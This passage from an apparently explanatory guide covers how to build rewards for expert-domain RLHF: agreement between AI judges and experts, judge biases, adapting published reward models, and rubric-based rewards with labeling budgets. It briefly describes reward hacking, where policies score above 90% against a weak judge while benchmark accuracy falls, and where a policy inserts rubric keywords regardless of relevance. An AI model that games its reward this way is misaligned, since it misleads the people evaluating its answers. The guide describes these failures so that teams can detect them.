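Four recent papers compare AI judges directly with experts. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) covers summaries, and *What Users Cannot See* covers emotional support. For *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared research reports written by AI. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) tests whether AI judges assess explanations of human rights rulings the way a lawyer does.

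| Source | What the AI judged | AI with experts | Other people with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* | Whether summaries fit the source | Alpha 0.65 for one judge | Alpha −0.35, crowdworkers |
| *What Users Cannot See* | Emotional support | Kappa 0.63 to 0.72 | Kappa 0.41 to 0.53, lay raters |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | Research reports | 68% raw agreement | 58%, one expert with another |
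| *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* | Explanations of rulings | Kappa mostly 0.2 to 0.4 | Not given |

The first two rows suggest that an AI judge can often replace crowdworkers, but they are weaker evidence that it can replace experts. In the emotional support study, the judges' scores look better because the researchers compared them with the average of two experts, which is steadier than either expert alone. The AI judges and the crowdworkers both tended to disagree with the experts on the fluency of summaries. The third row is based on 50 judgments of 10 pairs, and its 95% range is 54% to 80%, so the judge may be no better than another expert. The legal study used 30 documents and one expert, and its confidence intervals show that this was too few.

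In medicine, how well AI judges agree with experts depends on the task and the criterion. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that agreement was often moderate to strong but varied widely between tasks. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites one study in which the ratings of more than 400 physicians differed substantially from those of AI evaluators, and another in which the best of five AI judges matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria. A judge that reliably spots missing facts may still be poor at assessing whether a treatment is safe, so a team has to check the judge on each criterion separately.

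Many teams have few or no experts check their LLM judge. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) counted the experts who validated the judge in each of 49 studies. Thirteen studies used none, and 21 used between one and four.

### Errors that the judge and the policy share

An AI judge is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the model it is judging. If neither has learned that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, the judge will approve a fluent answer that leaves this out, and training will make such answers more common. Judges may also favor longer responses, whichever response comes first, and responses from models similar to themselves.

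Li and colleagues list some remedies, such as randomizing the order, hiding which model wrote each response and controlling for length. These don't give the judge knowledge it lacks, but supplying a clinical guideline or drug reference can, because the judge then compares the answer with a source. Using several judges helps less if they learned from similar data, and combining judges brought only limited improvement in the clinical study that *AI Consilium* cites.

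A policy can get high scores from the judge even when training has made it worse. Oh and colleagues trained policies on labels from a weak judge, then used the same judge to score the results. Win rates often passed 90% while accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. A team should therefore have people do the final evaluation, or at least use a judge from a different model family.

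### Adapting a published reward model

A published reward model has already learned general preferences from far more comparisons than most teams can buy. *Skywork-Reward-V2* introduced eight reward models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on 26 million comparisons. The 1.7-billion-parameter version had a higher average score across seven benchmarks than the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

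These scores don't measure how well the models would judge specialist answers. One of the 8-billion-parameter models scored 96.4% on the original RewardBench but only 77.3% on a benchmark of human preferences. The developers did not test whether a small set of expert comparisons could adapt their models to a new field, so a team would have to run that test itself.

A team with 1,500 expert comparisons can keep 500 for testing and train on the other 1,000. It can fine-tune a copy of a published reward model, train a second reward model from the same starting model as the policy, and compare both with the unmodified published model on the test set. If the unmodified model does just as well, the expert labels are more useful elsewhere. The team should also test the fine-tuned model on general comparisons, because training on a narrow set can make it less accurate on them. Finally, the team should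 do a short RLHF run, because the published model may come from a different model family than the policy.

### Turning expert rubrics into rewards

Experts can write criteria once, and an AI judge can then apply them to any number of responses. For the ibuprofen question, a pharmacist might give 5 points for the blood pressure warning, 3 for naming the drugs affected and 2 for suggesting an alternative. A response that meets the first and last criteria gets 7 out of 10, and the policy trains on a reward of 0.7.

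Judges that break a request into separate criteria do well on benchmarks. On RewardBench 2, the best such judge in the *Skywork-Reward-V2* comparison averaged 82.1%, against 84.1% for the leading Skywork model trained on the 26 million pairs. The judge was better on factual accuracy but worse on following precise instructions. It does not depend on experts to write its criteria, so the result is stronger evidence for using separate criteria than for having experts write them.

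Cost limits how many rubrics experts can write. *ProfBench* needed 10 to 20 hours per task. At $125 an hour, rubrics for 100 tasks would cost $125,000 to $250,000. Experts could instead write one rubric for each kind of question. Twenty of these, at 15 hours each, would cost $37,500, but they couldn't include details that matter for only one patient.

A policy can also learn to satisfy the wording of a rubric. For example, it might mention blood pressure in every answer about painkillers, even when the user has no blood pressure problem. Experts should read high-scoring responses after each round of training and add criteria for the faults they find. Comparisons still work better for qualities that experts struggle to put into words, such as a reassuring tone.

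### Choosing a method

Every method still needs some human labels that were not used in training. The minimums below are rough guides based on the margin of error and assume one label per item.

| Method | Human labels to keep for checking | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection | 1,000 comparisons chosen at random, because the selected pairs are unusual | 3 points |
| People judge doubtful cases | 300 random pairs from those the AI labeled confidently | 3 points if 90% are right |
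| AI feedback | 400 random comparisons for each main kind of prompt | 4 points |
| Adapted reward model | 500 expert comparisons | 4 points |
| Rubric with an AI judge | 200 responses that experts score on every criterion | 5 to 6 points per criterion |

Whatever the method, the team also needs about 300 comparisons between the finished policy and the starting one.

With few experts and many prompts, a team should let an AI label the pairs and have its experts label the doubtful ones. Suppose ten clinicians can supply 4,000 comparisons. The team could keep 1,000 random ones for testing the reward model, use 300 to check confident AI labels, and use the other 2,700 on doubtful pairs over two or three rounds. If the clinicians reject many of the confident labels, the AI is getting the task wrong, and the team should rewrite its instructions before going on. If most prompts fall into a few kinds,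 writing rubrics is a good use of some of the clinicians' hours.

Constant updating works best in a product with many users and weak signals. The team should ask a small share of users to choose between two responses, since the DeepMind method learns from comparisons, not heart or thumb ratings. It should ask them only about tone or clarity and leave accuracy to annotators or experts. At first, the team should run the method alongside random selection of pairs to find out whether choosing them is worth the extra computing.

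A team with neither experts nor users can combine a published reward model with AI feedback and base its rubrics on published professional guidelines. It still has to buy a test set of expert comparisons. At the lawyers' rate of $4 per judgment, 400 comparisons cost $1,600, so nearly all projects can afford to check their AI judge. If the team can't find anyone qualified to make the comparisons, it can't tell whether training has improved the answers, and it should keep to tasks that a program can check.
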